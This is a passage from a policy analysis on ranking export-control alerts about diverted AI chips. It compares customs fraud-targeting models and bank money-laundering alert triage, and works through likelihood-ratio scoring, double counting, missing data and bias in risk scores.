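These early studies all tested predictions against old records. Kim, Tsai and colleagues planned a live trial at two Nigerian ports in 2020. Officers would first inspect as usual while researchers compared the results with the predictions. They would then see the predictions before inspecting, and finally inspect fewer shipments. The results do not seem to be public. Kim, Mai and colleagues reported finding, while piloting DATE in a live setting, that changing trade patterns could be "fatal to the model performance", so they began to study random checks. By then, the WCO had offered the model to its member agencies.

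The most promising recent test of software for choosing which shipments to inspect is a randomized trial in Pakistan. *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, compares the country's existing software with a possible replacement. Both sort declarations into red, yellow and green channels, which determine how closely officers check the papers and the goods. The trial was due to run from January 25 to March 31, 2026, but the registry lists it as ongoing, and no results appear to be available. According to iAfrica, Tunisia's customs service has also announced a machine-learning tool, without giving results.

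In an October 2024 field experiment outside customs, food inspectors in Hangzhou, China, compared 100 batches of samples planned by people with 100 guided by a model. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (2026) reports that the model's guidance improved detection, but that officials used the scores crudely, treating them as a cutoff and spreading inspections almost evenly among the places above it. They also assigned 14 batches to wholesale markets, which the model had rated as fairly low-risk, and found nothing there. Because the samples were so small, the experiment is better evidence of how officials use a ranking than of how accurate the ranking is.

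Inspectors' information and incentives can matter as much as how shipments are ranked. In *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues studied import declarations in Madagascar that the customs service already considered high-risk. When inspectors received an outside estimate of the goods' value, they found fraud 21.7 percentage points more often. Monitoring the inspectors led them to scan more shipments, but the paper reports no increase in fraud found or revenue collected. Corruption seemed to limit the benefit of better information where large sums were at stake. For a chip alert, the equivalent of the value estimate might be an estimate of how many servers the buyer's site can power.

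### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

Customs officers check goods that are still in port, and they hold the container if an importer won't answer a question. A reviewer of chip alerts has to check goods that left months ago, and may need a foreign government's permission to inspect them.

| | Customs inspection | Chip alert |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the goods | At the border, before release | Abroad, often already sold on |
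| What the agency ranks | Every declared shipment | Only chips that raised an alert |
| If the trader won't cooperate | The agency keeps the goods | The agency may learn nothing |
| Result of a check | Usually clear within days | May stay unknown |
| Confirmed cases to learn from | Tens of thousands in the Nigerian data | Very few |

Missing results would be most harmful in random checks, which are used to estimate how common diversion is. Suppose officials pick 100 alerts at random, get clear answers on 80 and find one diversion. The diversion rate among the 100 could be anywhere from 1%, if the other 20 are all innocent, to 21%, if they are all diversions. Smugglers have more reason than honest operators to refuse a visit, so leaving out the unresolved alerts would make diversion look rarer than it is.

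An importer who understates a price puts the false figure in the declaration, where software can compare it with the weight, the type of goods and thousands of similar shipments. A chip smuggler may declare the right product at the right price but misstate the end user or divert the chips after delivery, so the export filing alone would be a much weaker basis for a risk score.

BIS could not train a model like DATE either. DATE's training data held roughly 64,000 confirmed frauds, and its accuracy kept rising quickly until it had about two years of records. *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection* (Park and Kim, 2022) found that customs agencies could detect up to 2 to 11 times as much fraud by sharing what their models had learned, but export agencies have few confirmed chip diversions to pool. A short list of weighted rules would be a more realistic start, as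 long as BIS tests them and records every outcome, including "could not find out".

Customs methods would be better suited to the buyer's next purchase. BIS can't hold a server that is already in Johor, but if the buyer ignores questions about it, the unresolved alert could raise the risk score of the next shipment to that buyer while the goods are still in the United States. The Automated Targeting System already assesses exports, so this might need only a new rule in existing software. The rule would not cover servers shipped from Taiwan or sold by a reseller in Singapore, and it would not penalize a buyer who never orders again.

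## How banks sort money-laundering alerts

A bank often reviews a payment after the money has gone, much as a BIS reviewer looks into a chip that is already in Johor. Banks already watch their own customers, sort the resulting alerts and report some to the government, which is close to what the Chip Security Act would require of chipmakers.

### From alert to report

Suppose a bank's software had flagged the $1.5 million that another company sent through Hao Global to Lenovo in the Gatekeeper case. The steps below broadly follow FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a Treasury notice on the paperwork for suspicious activity reports.

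1. A detection rule raises the alert. The rule might look for accounts that receive more than $1 million and pay out nearly all of it within three days.
2. Software adds what the bank already knows, such as the company's age, owners, usual turnover and earlier alerts. Banks call this enrichment.
3. A reviewer decides whether the alert is a false positive. A property firm completing a purchase would have a good explanation, while a shell company with no other income would not.
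4. If the alert looks real, an investigator builds a case, perhaps by asking for an invoice or finding out who owns the company that sent the money.
5. A senior employee or a committee decides whether the activity is suspicious enough to report.
6. The bank files a suspicious activity report within 30 days of detecting the activity, or records why it did not. If the activity continues, the bank reports again every 90 days.

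For a chip alert, enrichment could include a new location check. Before anyone opens the alert, software could query the unresponsive chip again and check whether other chips in the building have also stopped replying.

### How many alerts become reports

The best public figures come from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. Its *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 member banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 per 100 alerts. At the 13 banks that provided the figure, an average of 42% of cases ended in a report.

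| Stage | Number | How calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | Starting point |
| Cases opened | About 95 | 40 reports ÷ 42% |
| Reports filed | About 40 | 640,000 ÷ 16 million |
| Reports that lead authorities to contact the bank | 1 or 2 | Median of 4% of reports |

FinCEN points out that the alerts in the survey concern only money laundering, while the reports also cover fraud. The share of money-laundering alerts that end in a report may therefore be below 4%. But one report can draw on several alerts, so more than 4% of alerts may have contributed to a report.

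Estimates of the time this work takes per report filed differ by a factor of ten. FinCEN assumed that a bank or other filer needs 20 minutes to decide on a new case and another 25 minutes to document a decision not to report. At that rate, documenting closed cases took 1.3 million hours in 2019, about a quarter of all the work FinCEN counted. All of that work came to 1.98 hours per report filed. In a later survey of 15 banks, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) put the figure at 21.41 hours.

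FinCEN's estimate left out the work of running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts and building cases. The bank survey divided the yearly hours of all staff involved in the reports by the number of reports, so it included time spent on alerts that did not lead to a report. FinCEN replied, fairly, that the survey probably did not represent all banks, but the survey's method comes closer to the total time a large bank spends per report.

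Most estimates of how long it takes to review an alert come from companies that sell monitoring software. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* cites the research firm Everest Group's average of 30 to 45 minutes for a first review. The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people on compliance, who would have worked over 28 million hours a year at 2,000 hours each. Spending 30 minutes on each of 16 million alerts would have taken 8 million of those hours. The vendors' figure is therefore plausible, but this calculation doesn't confirm it.

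### Where the 90 to 95 percent figure comes from

People in the industry often say that 90 to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false positives. Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (2017) credits the figure to a report by the accounting firm PwC. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) gives "more than 90 percent" for most banks, in a footnote that cites no data. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, gives a range of about 70 to 95% and warns that such data are hard to collect. EY's *AML Transaction Monitoring* (2018) found that few alerts led to reports, though the share varied considerably between sectors.

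Sayari (2026), a company that sells risk data, applied the 90 to 95% figure to a different task, handling alerts that arise because a customer shares a name with somebody else.

The survey of 19 banks supports the figure better than any of these claims do. About 90% of alerts never became cases, and about 96% did not lead to a report. Both numbers reflect the banks' decisions, which may not match what their customers had done. In the standard process that PwC (2019) outlines, a bank that finds an alert unsuspicious closes it as a false positive. So a money launderer whom a reviewer wrongly clears counts as a false positive, and an innocent customer whom the bank reports counts as a success.

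So the figure can't predict how many chip alerts will involve no diversion. But it suggests that reviewers close most alerts even in a mature monitoring system run by companies with large compliance staffs.

### How much authorities use the reports

The 4% in the bank survey is a median among banks that record law enforcement inquiries. It doesn't count the many investigators who read a report without contacting the bank. According to the IRS (2026), its criminal investigators searched reports from banks and other businesses in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025, and 11.7% of their investigations began with one. These include the reports banks must file on large cash transactions, but suspicious activity reports accounted for about nine in ten of the investigations that began with a report, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

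Both sets of figures can be right. Few of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports filed that year started an investigation, but a report that nobody noticed at first can become useful when its subject comes under suspicion for another reason. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely don't track their use of the reports, so the share that ever proves useful is unknown. In FinCEN's own survey, 91% of users said the data were valuable for detecting and deterring crime. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that investigators will always value more information and that such a survey doesn't measure effectiveness.

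### Testing the line and parking weak alerts

Banks can reduce false positives by changing the threshold at which a rule raises an alert. Suppose a rule flags new business customers who send more than $50,000 abroad in a week. To check whether the threshold is too low, analysts look at alerts just above it, for example between $50,000 and $60,000. If investigators reported none of the last 200, the bank might raise the threshold to $60,000. A small risk would remain, because even if 1.5% of such alerts deserved a report, a sample of 200 would include none of them about one time in 20.

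Analysts check whether the alert threshold is too high by investigating customers just below it. Suppose 2,000 customers sent between $40,000 and $50,000, and analysts pick 200 of them at random. If 6 of the 200 deserve a report, the rule is probably missing about 60 of the 2,000.

BIS or a chipmaker could do the same with missing replies. If an alert is triggered after 14 days without a reply, analysts could investigate a sample of chips that had not replied for 10 to 13 days. This kind of test finds only cases just below the alert threshold, so it would miss chips that nobody had registered.

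A bank can also use a scoring model to rank the alerts its rules raise. The model usually learns from investigators' past decisions, so it predicts what an investigator would do with an alert, not whether the money came from crime. If investigators have been reporting harmless payments out of caution, the model will give similar payments high scores. It also can't find activity that no rule flagged.

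A bank can use the scores to decide how much attention each alert gets. It might send high-scoring alerts straight to an investigator, send mid-scoring ones to a first review, and park the rest. A parked alert stays open, but nobody works on it until a time limit expires or something changes, such as a new alert about the same customer.

Parking would suit alerts about missing replies from chips quite well. If one server at an established data center stops replying, the alert could wait two weeks. It could close automatically if the server sends a valid reply from the right place, and return to the queue if other servers from the same shipment also stop replying. The valid reply would show where the chip was, whereas inactivity in a bank account explains nothing. But two weeks is enough time to move a server, so an alert about a contradicted location should never be parked. Any random checks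 should include parked alerts.

Vendors claim large savings from automated triage, but their figures need careful reading. In an example from Sayari, a bank gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which up to 9,500 are false positives. Sayari's product resolves 70% of the alerts automatically, which leaves about 2,500 false positives, or "~25%" of the original 10,000 alerts. But people would have 3,000 alerts left to review, and about 83% of those would still be false positives.

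The example also assumes that the software never closes a real alert. If 1% of the 7,000 alerts it closed were real, the bank would miss 70 of its 500 real alerts every day. Sanction Scanner advertises a 70 to 80% cut in false positives, but that figure means little without the number of real cases missed. The test of DATE on Nigerian customs records was more informative because it also measured how much fraud the model would have missed.

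### Why banks report too much

A bank that reports an innocent customer usually loses little more than staff time, but one that misses a criminal may face a penalty. This encourages defensive reporting, which means reporting activity mainly to avoid blame. A simple model shows how strong the incentive can be. The bank gains by reporting whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{q \cdot F}$$

where *p* is the chance that the activity is criminal, *c* the extra cost of reporting it instead of closing the case, *q* the chance that regulators discover a missed crime, and *F* the penalty. With an invented extra cost of $100, a 1% chance of discovery and a $1 million penalty, the bank should report anything with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the penalty doubles, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

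Reporting a case can take little more time than closing it, because closing a case also takes paperwork. For a simple report from a business that isn't a bank, such as a money-transfer company that files electronically in batches, FinCEN assumed 45 minutes of writing and filing. Documenting a closure takes 25 minutes, so deciding not to report saves only 20. Meanwhile, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on just three companies, including TD Bank, in fiscal 2025.

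Much of the evidence that banks respond this way comes from people on the banks' side. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer told the Senate that examiners judge large banks by numbers such as alerts generated and reports filed, and do not know of or consider the banks' successes in helping to catch criminals. In Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer recalls that many reports described unusual but lawful conduct. Suspicious activity reports rose from 2.75 million in 2019 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. Defensive reporting would produce such a rise, but so would more fraud or better detection.

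AI may add to the volume. A specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to guarantee more reports, but "not necessarily better" ones.

### Proposals to change the incentive

On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule to judge anti-money-laundering programs more by their results than by their procedures, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Once a bank had properly set up its program, regulators could take certain actions over how the bank ran it only for the most serious deficiencies (FinCEN, 2026). They would also have to consult FinCEN before taking some of those actions. FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, as Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* notes.

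The proposal would lower the formula's expected penalty for an honest miss, so banks could close more weak cases. But banks could also become careless, because regulators would find it harder to act on small failures before they grew.

Another option is to raise the dollar amounts that trigger a report. A FinCEN analysis cited by GAO found that doubling them would have cut banks' suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018 and their cash reports by 65%. That would save work, but it would drop small transactions whether or not they were suspicious. The American Bankers Association wants banks to be able to mark their most important reports and to hear more about what happened to them. Banks typically get no feedback after filing a report, but the IRS began a program in March 2025 to provide some.

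### What chipmakers and BIS can learn

The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give chipmakers little discretion over which failed checks to report. The closest banking equivalent is the currency transaction report, which banks must file whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. Banks and others filed 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2025. In the survey of 19 banks, an average of 0.44% of the reports led authorities to contact the bank. GAO found that law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 through 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

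Yet two-thirds of the criminal investigations the IRS opened in fiscal 2025 involved a main subject with at least one such report. This suggests that BIS should store reports of missing replies where investigators can search them, and open cases only for those that rank high. If BIS opened a case for every report, investigators could miss the few about contradicted locations among thousands about broken servers.

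Some versions of the bill require a report only when a company has suspicions or credible evidence. These would give chipmakers more discretion, as banks have with suspicious activity reports. A chipmaker that feared penalties might send BIS hundreds of trivial alerts, yet find reasons not to report a customer that buys $2 billion of hardware.

Several changes could help with both problems:

- BIS could judge companies on whether they investigated alerts reasonably, instead of counting their reports or punishing every missed diversion.
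- When it samples the alerts that companies have closed, it could pay extra attention to their largest customers.
- Companies could grade their reports, so that a reply from Hong Kong didn't look the same as a silent server.
- BIS could tell the company how each case ended, for example "chip found" or "address out of date", without revealing anyone else's records.

Feedback on chip alerts would be easier to arrange than feedback in banking. More than 12,000 institutions filed suspicious activity reports in 2019, although ten of them filed nearly half. Only a handful of chipmakers and server builders would presumably send most chip alerts, so BIS could meet each of them regularly.

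### Joint alerts from FinCEN and BIS

Bank reports already help enforce export controls. In June 2022, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to watch for attempts to evade controls on exports to Russia and Belarus. That alert contains 22 warning signs, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert*. The agencies issued another alert in May 2023, and in September FinCEN published an analysis of the resulting reports, according to JD Supra.

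In a later notice, FinCEN and BIS (2023) extended the effort to cover export-control evasion worldwide. They asked banks to put the key term "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT" in relevant reports so investigators can find them with a single search. BIS said the key term would enable more investigations and additions to the Entity List.

The term covers every kind of controlled export, from aircraft parts to AI chips. FinCEN's list of alerts, advisories and notices for fiscal 2025 includes no joint publication with BIS and nothing specifically about chips. A separate term for AI chips would make the relevant reports easier to find. The agencies could publish it alongside the warning signs that Morrison Foerster lists for banks, such as a new company that starts making large international payments soon after a change in export controls.

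Through FinCEN's Section 314(a) program, law enforcement agencies can also ask thousands of financial institutions whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. In fiscal 2025, agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive responses. The program requires credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering, so a failed location check alone would not be enough to justify a request.

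A key term helps only if the bank recognizes an export problem. Hao Global's bank might have reported the $1.5 million as ordinary money laundering, so a BIS reviewer with an alert about Hao Global's servers should search for the buyer's name as well as the key term.

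## Combining the evidence into a risk score

A reviewer who searched for Hao Global might find a bank report, a missed check-in and a company with almost no assets. The reviewer would then have to decide how suspicious these facts are together, and whether to rank the alert above one about another buyer. A risk score applies the same reasoning to every alert. It can be a points total or an estimated probability of diversion, and there are four main ways to calculate it.

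### Four scoring methods

| Method | Data it needs | What it can show a reviewer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | Weights chosen by experts or estimated from past cases | Points for each sign | Counts overlapping signs twice, and the total is not a probability |
| Likelihood ratios | A base rate, and how often each sign appears with and without diversion | How far each sign moved the odds | Gives extreme probabilities when signs overlap |
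| Trained classifier | Many alerts with known outcomes | An estimate of which facts mattered | Learns accidents of a few cases, or patterns that have since changed |
| Graph model | Links between companies, people and shipments, plus some known outcomes | The chain of links to a suspect | Spreads suspicion through wrong or meaningless links |

A points table is the easiest method to use. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) built one for judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. It uses age and earlier missed court dates, both known to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. They estimated a weight for each with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, then scaled the weights to a maximum of 10 and rounded them. A 23-year-old with one earlier missed date scores 6 points for age and 6 for the missed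 date, for a total of 12. A 40-year-old with the same record scores 2 + 6 = 8.

They estimated that releasing everyone who scored below 10.5 would have halved the number of defendants who needed bail and raised the share who missed court only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, used 64 facts and did almost no better.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears with diversion than without it. If 40% of diversions and 10% of innocent alerts involve a new buyer, the ratio is 4. Multiplying the base-rate odds of diversion by such ratios gives new odds, which can be converted to a probability, as the four alerts below show.

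A trained classifier, such as the DATE model for Nigerian customs, learns the weights from data. It might learn that a new buyer matters only when the reseller is also new. Software can estimate afterwards which facts raised a score, but the estimate describes the model's arithmetic and may not give an investigator anything to check.

Graphs of the links between companies can help even without machine learning. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe that shares a phone number with a supplier of engines to the Russian military. When CSIS wrote, some time after the October 2022 chip controls, BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel, which would rarely reveal such a link.

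A graph model also learns from the links between records. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) linked customs declarations that shared an importer or a product code, so that the model could use related shipments when scoring a new one. To imitate a customs service that inspects 5% of shipments, the researchers hid 95% of the inspection results. The model learned first from all the declarations and then from the few with known results. The table shows how many of the top-ranked 1% of shipments were fraudulent.

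| Country | Fraud rate | DATE, all importers | Graph model, all importers | DATE, new importers | Graph model, new importers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| B | 4.1% | 15.2% | 40.1% | 6.6% | 53.9% |
| C | 8.2% | 80.3% | 86.9% | 77.3% | 90.5% |

The graph model was far better in country B, the source of the paper's headline increase of up to 252% in recall, but no better in country A, where fraud was rarest. Chip alerts would probably resemble country A more closely, but even there the model had several hundred known frauds to learn from, likely more than a chip-alert model would have.

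### Why few confirmed cases favor simple models

Flexible models need many confirmed cases. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg found this in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (2014), using simulations based on patients with head injuries or head and neck cancer. Logistic regression became stable with roughly 20 to 50 patients who had the outcome for each variable in the model. Random forests and neural networks were still unstable with more than 200 per variable, and they looked much more accurate on the data used to train them than on new patients.

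By these figures, a regression using all eight warning signs from the comparison of smuggling cases above would need 160 to 400 confirmed diversions, and a more flexible model would need over 1,600. The public record contains six cases, most of them unproven. The figures come from medical research, so the exact numbers may differ for diversions, but BIS has far fewer cases than either model would need.

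There may be too few cases even for a regression. Van der Ploeg and his co-authors warn that every method does badly with very little data. The reasons for starting with a simple model are therefore mostly practical. Experts can choose its weights before there are enough cases to estimate them, and other people can see those weights and dispute them.

Simple scores lose some accuracy. Jung and colleagues tested short points tables on 22 public datasets, using at most five facts and whole-number weights from −3 to 3. On average, a randomly chosen positive case outscored a randomly chosen negative one 87% of the time, compared with 92% for random forests. They explain mathematically that rounding weights and leaving out facts act like random noise, which harms a ranking fairly little. A smuggler who knows which facts the table leaves out could exploit those gaps, which would make the errors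 much less random.

Small tests can also make one method look better by luck. *Interpretable Modelling of a Streptococcal Exposure–Associated Neuropsychiatric Profile in a Pediatric Cohort* compared several methods on 96 participants, 24 of whom had the profile the researchers wanted to predict. A tree-based method did best when given all the variables, and logistic regression was more stable when given fewer. But the final test contained only seven positive cases, so finding one more would raise recall by 14 percentage points.

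An advantage of likelihood ratios is that BIS could measure one of the two rates in each ratio early, in this case by sampling ordinary buyers and counting how many are new. The other rate, the share of diversions that involve new buyers, would remain uncertain. If 8 of 20 confirmed diversions involved new buyers, the best estimate would be 40%, but a 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 64%. If 10% of innocent alerts also involved new buyers, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 6, even before allowing for smugglers who are never caught.

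### From a base rate to a probability

If the pieces of evidence are independent, the calculation is

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots$$

The prior odds come from the base rate, each *LR* is a likelihood ratio, and the posterior odds are the alert's odds after the reviewer has considered the evidence. Dividing the posterior odds by one plus the posterior odds gives a probability.

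The four alerts below and their ratios are invented. The base rate is 1 in 500, so the prior odds are 1 to 499. An onward-shipment record is one that suggests the buyer has sent earlier goods on to another country.

| Alert | Chips | Evidence and likelihood ratios | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Established university (0.2), clean reseller (0.5) | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| B | 2,048 | New buyer (4), reseller with unresolved alerts (5), onward-shipment record (20) | 400 | 0.44 |
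| C | 20,000 | Vetted cloud operator (0.05) | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| D | 64 | Onward-shipment record (20), address shared with a dissolved buyer (10) | 200 | 0.29 |

For alert B, the posterior odds are 400 / 499 = 0.80, so the probability is 0.80 / 1.80 = 0.44. A ratio below 1 is evidence of innocence, so the university and the clean reseller make alert A a tenth as suspicious as a typical alert.

Because the base rate is low, even strong evidence can leave the probability low. An onward-shipment record with a likelihood ratio of 20 would, by itself, raise the probability only from 0.2% to about 4%.

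Nobody knows the real base rate, so these probabilities are less reliable than the order they produce. At a base rate of 1 in 5,000, B's probability would fall to about 0.07 and D's to about 0.04, but B would still rank first. A wrong base rate would mostly affect how many alerts a manager decides to review.

Alerts can start from different base rates. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) considers a ship with 5,000 containers and gives each one a starting probability based on its risk profile. An alert about a contradicted location could likewise start with higher odds than one about a missing reply. The prior odds would then already reflect the type of alert, so adding a likelihood ratio for it would count it twice.

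### When two signs repeat the same fact

Alert B has a similar problem. Established distributors may turn new companies away, so many new buyers, honest or not, buy from the same few small resellers. Those resellers also have more unresolved alerts. The table uses invented percentages to show the effect.

| Sign | Share of diversions | Share of innocent alerts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
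| New buyer | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Reseller with unresolved alerts | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| Both, if independent | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Both, as counted | 16% | 2% | 8 |

Once a reviewer knows that the buyer is new, the reseller's record only doubles the odds, so the two signs together should get a ratio of 8. This lowers B's combined ratio from 400 to 8 × 20 = 160 and its probability from 0.44 to 0.24, which puts B behind D. The rest of the example uses 0.24 for B and assumes that D's two signs come from separate events. If D's onward-shipment record were about the dissolved buyer at the same address, D would need a similar correction.

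Counting pairs of signs takes even more confirmed cases than counting single signs. A cautious substitute is to group related signs and use only the strongest in each group. For B, the buyer and reseller would then share a single ratio of 5, giving a probability of 0.17. A regression corrects for some overlap because it estimates all the weights together, but it needs confirmed cases that BIS lacks.

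Points tables can double count in the same way, because adding points is the same as multiplying ratios. If each point doubled the odds, an onward-shipment record would be worth 4 points, a shared address 3, and B's combined buyer and reseller sign 3. B and D would then tie at 7 points, since rounding removes the difference between 0.24 and 0.29. The tie matters little, because the ratios are too rough to support such a fine distinction.

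### Ranking by probability and by size

Multiplying an alert's probability by the number of chips gives the expected number of diverted chips, and a very different order.

| Alert | Probability | Rank by probability | Expected diverted chips | Rank by expected chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 3 | 0.002 | 4 |
| B | 0.24 | 2 | 497 | 1 |
| C | 0.0001 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 0.29 | 1 | 18 | 2 |

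D is slightly more likely than B to be a diversion, but B could involve 32 times as many chips. C ranks above A only because of its size.

It makes sense to store probability and size separately, even if reviewers usually sort alerts by their product. Alert C's two expected chips come from a tiny chance of losing 20,000, but another alert could have the same expected value from a 25% chance of losing eight. If the database kept only the expected value, reviewers couldn't tell these alerts apart, although they may justify different action. The graph model for customs, like DATE, predicts the chance of fraud and the revenue separately.

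The two numbers also change for different reasons. Repairing a network connection might confirm that 1,900 of B's chips are where they should be, leaving at most 148 missing. A new company record might change the probability but not the number of chips. A large order can itself be a warning sign if the buyer has nowhere to run the chips, so a score that mixes size with probability could easily count the order's size twice.

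The expected number of diverted chips assumes that either all of an alert's chips were diverted or none were. It also counts every chip equally, so the record should include the chips' total processing performance for comparisons between chip models.

### Missing and outdated records

If nobody has looked up D's reseller, the neutral choice is a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. If the software instead treated the missing result as a clean record and applied a ratio of 0.5, D's probability would fall from 0.29 to 0.17, and D would rank below B even though nobody had checked the reseller.

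A missing record is sometimes evidence itself, as when a reseller has its invoices but won't name its customer. The database should therefore distinguish "not checked", "no such record" and "refused". Of these, only "refused" might deserve a likelihood ratio above 1, and only if reviewers find that honest companies refuse less often than dishonest ones.

Foreign customs data also cover some countries better than others. Buyers in well-documented countries will have more onward-shipment records, and therefore higher scores, even if diversion is equally common elsewhere. Showing how many of the expected records were available would help reviewers notice this bias.

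Evidence should be dated so that it can count for less as it ages. Avellar and Grunewald consider customer checks a useful screen before export but not a way to monitor a buyer afterwards. A simple way to discount old evidence is to move its ratio gradually back toward 1. If the evidence that C is a vetted operator lost half its weight every two years (an invented rate), a ratio of 0.05 would become about 0.22 after two years and 0.47 after four. By then, C's expected number of diverted chips would have risen from 2 to 19, just above D's.

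The meaning of a warning sign can also change. If smugglers stop forming new companies and start buying old ones, a buyer's recent incorporation becomes weaker evidence of smuggling. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) surveys methods for detecting such changes, which typically monitor how a model behaves or performs. Performance is hard to monitor when outcomes are known late. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorizing chips over mobile networks, notes that investigators in recent smuggling cases reconstructed the diversions from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. Prosecutors allege that the ALX exports began in October 2022, but they brought charges only in August 2025, so a model trained in 2024 might have counted ALX's shipments as innocent.

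### Nationality and past enforcement

A risk score can be unfair even when each sign it uses looks relevant. In August 2020, before a court could rule on the case, Britain's Home Office agreed to stop using a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), applicants of certain "suspect" nationalities automatically got a red rating. The Home Office denied that this was discriminatory.

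Export law treats a chip in China differently from one in Japan, and the location of a company's headquarters can determine whether it needs a license. But a director's nationality is not evidence of where the chips are. Having a Chinese director is a poor warning sign, even though prosecutors have charged several Chinese nationals, because a great many honest companies in Singapore and Malaysia also have Chinese directors.

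Deleting the nationality field would not completely solve the problem, because names, languages and banks can stand in for it. Errors in matching records can have the same effect. A program that loosely matches Roman spellings of Chinese names, like those in the Johor example, would mistakenly link more Chinese-owned companies to a suspect. A safer rule would use country only for a stated legal or physical reason, such as a license requirement or a reply from the wrong place, and require a registration number or similar proof before a name match affects the score.

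The visa tool also had a feedback problem. A high number of "adverse events", which included visa refusals, could put a nationality on the suspect list. Red applications were refused more often, so being on the list could lead to refusals that helped keep a nationality there.

B's ratio of 5 for a reseller with unresolved alerts carries the same risk. Suppose two resellers have equally honest customers, and reviewers fail to resolve 10% of the alerts they open. If they open 50 alerts about the first reseller and 10 about the second, the first will have five unresolved alerts and the second will have one. A score that used these totals would send reviewers back to the first reseller, where they would find still more unresolved alerts. Dividing each total by the number of alerts opened would give the same rate, 10%, for both resellers.

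Rates don't help with companies that nobody has checked. The customs simulations by Kim and colleagues have this weakness because they marked importers as high-risk if their past fraud rates were above the 90th percentile. The random checks described earlier are one remedy. BIS should also score companies on what past investigations found, not on whether they were investigated.

### What a reviewer should see beside the score

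Reviewers need to see reasons they can check. In an invented example, the screen for alert B might show a probability of 24%, a count of 2,048 chips and the following details.

| Evidence | Effect on the odds | Source | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buyer, and a reseller with unresolved alerts | × 8 | Company registry, March 2026; BIS alert log, November 2026 | Are the reseller's other alerts about this same buyer? |
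| Onward-shipment record | × 20 | Foreign customs data, June 2026 | Is the company in the record really this buyer? |
| Power at the declared site | None | Not checked | How much power has the utility connected? |

Without the onward-shipment record, B's probability would fall from 24% to 1.6%, and its expected number of diverted chips from 497 to 32. The record could belong to another company with a similar name, so the reviewer should confirm the name before starting any lengthy investigation of the reseller.

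The table should also include evidence of innocence, because a high score can influence how reviewers read the other evidence. Foxglove, the legal group that challenged the visa tool, argued that a red rating made caseworkers give more weight to evidence against an applicant. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.6% of red ones. That gap doesn't prove Foxglove's point, since weaker applications should get more red ratings. But a chief inspector had already described the tool in a 2017 report as a "de facto decision-making tool".

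Caseworkers also had to justify approving a red application to a more senior officer, which made refusal the easier choice and may have added to the effect. If reviewers of chip alerts had to explain closing a high-scoring alert but not keeping it open, they would have a similar reason to keep weak cases open. Asking for a short written reason for either decision would be fairer, and would also show whether reviewers are relying on the evidence or just repeating the score.

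## Lower priority for vetted data-center operators

A trusted operator is a data-center operator that officials have vetted in advance and treat more lightly in return for reporting or audits. Alert C ranked near the bottom in the previous example because a trusted operator ran the chips, which gave the alert a likelihood ratio of 0.05. That is a generous discount, because if trusted operators produced 60% of innocent alerts, a ratio of 0.05 would mean they produced only 3% of diversions. Nobody has measured the real ratio, so whether the discount is justified depends on how reliable the vetting is.

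### What vetting can establish

| Subject | Useful evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Registry extracts and the names of the people in control | The owners sell the company, or a nominee hides the real owner |
| Customers | Contracts, usage records and checks on who owns each customer | A customer resells its computing time |
| Physical security | A site visit, access logs and rules for removing equipment | An employee with a key joins the scheme |
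| Inventory | Serial numbers matched to racks and purchase records | The list is out of date, or some servers are dummies |
| Consent to inspection | A signed agreement to allow visits at short notice | The local government keeps US officials out |

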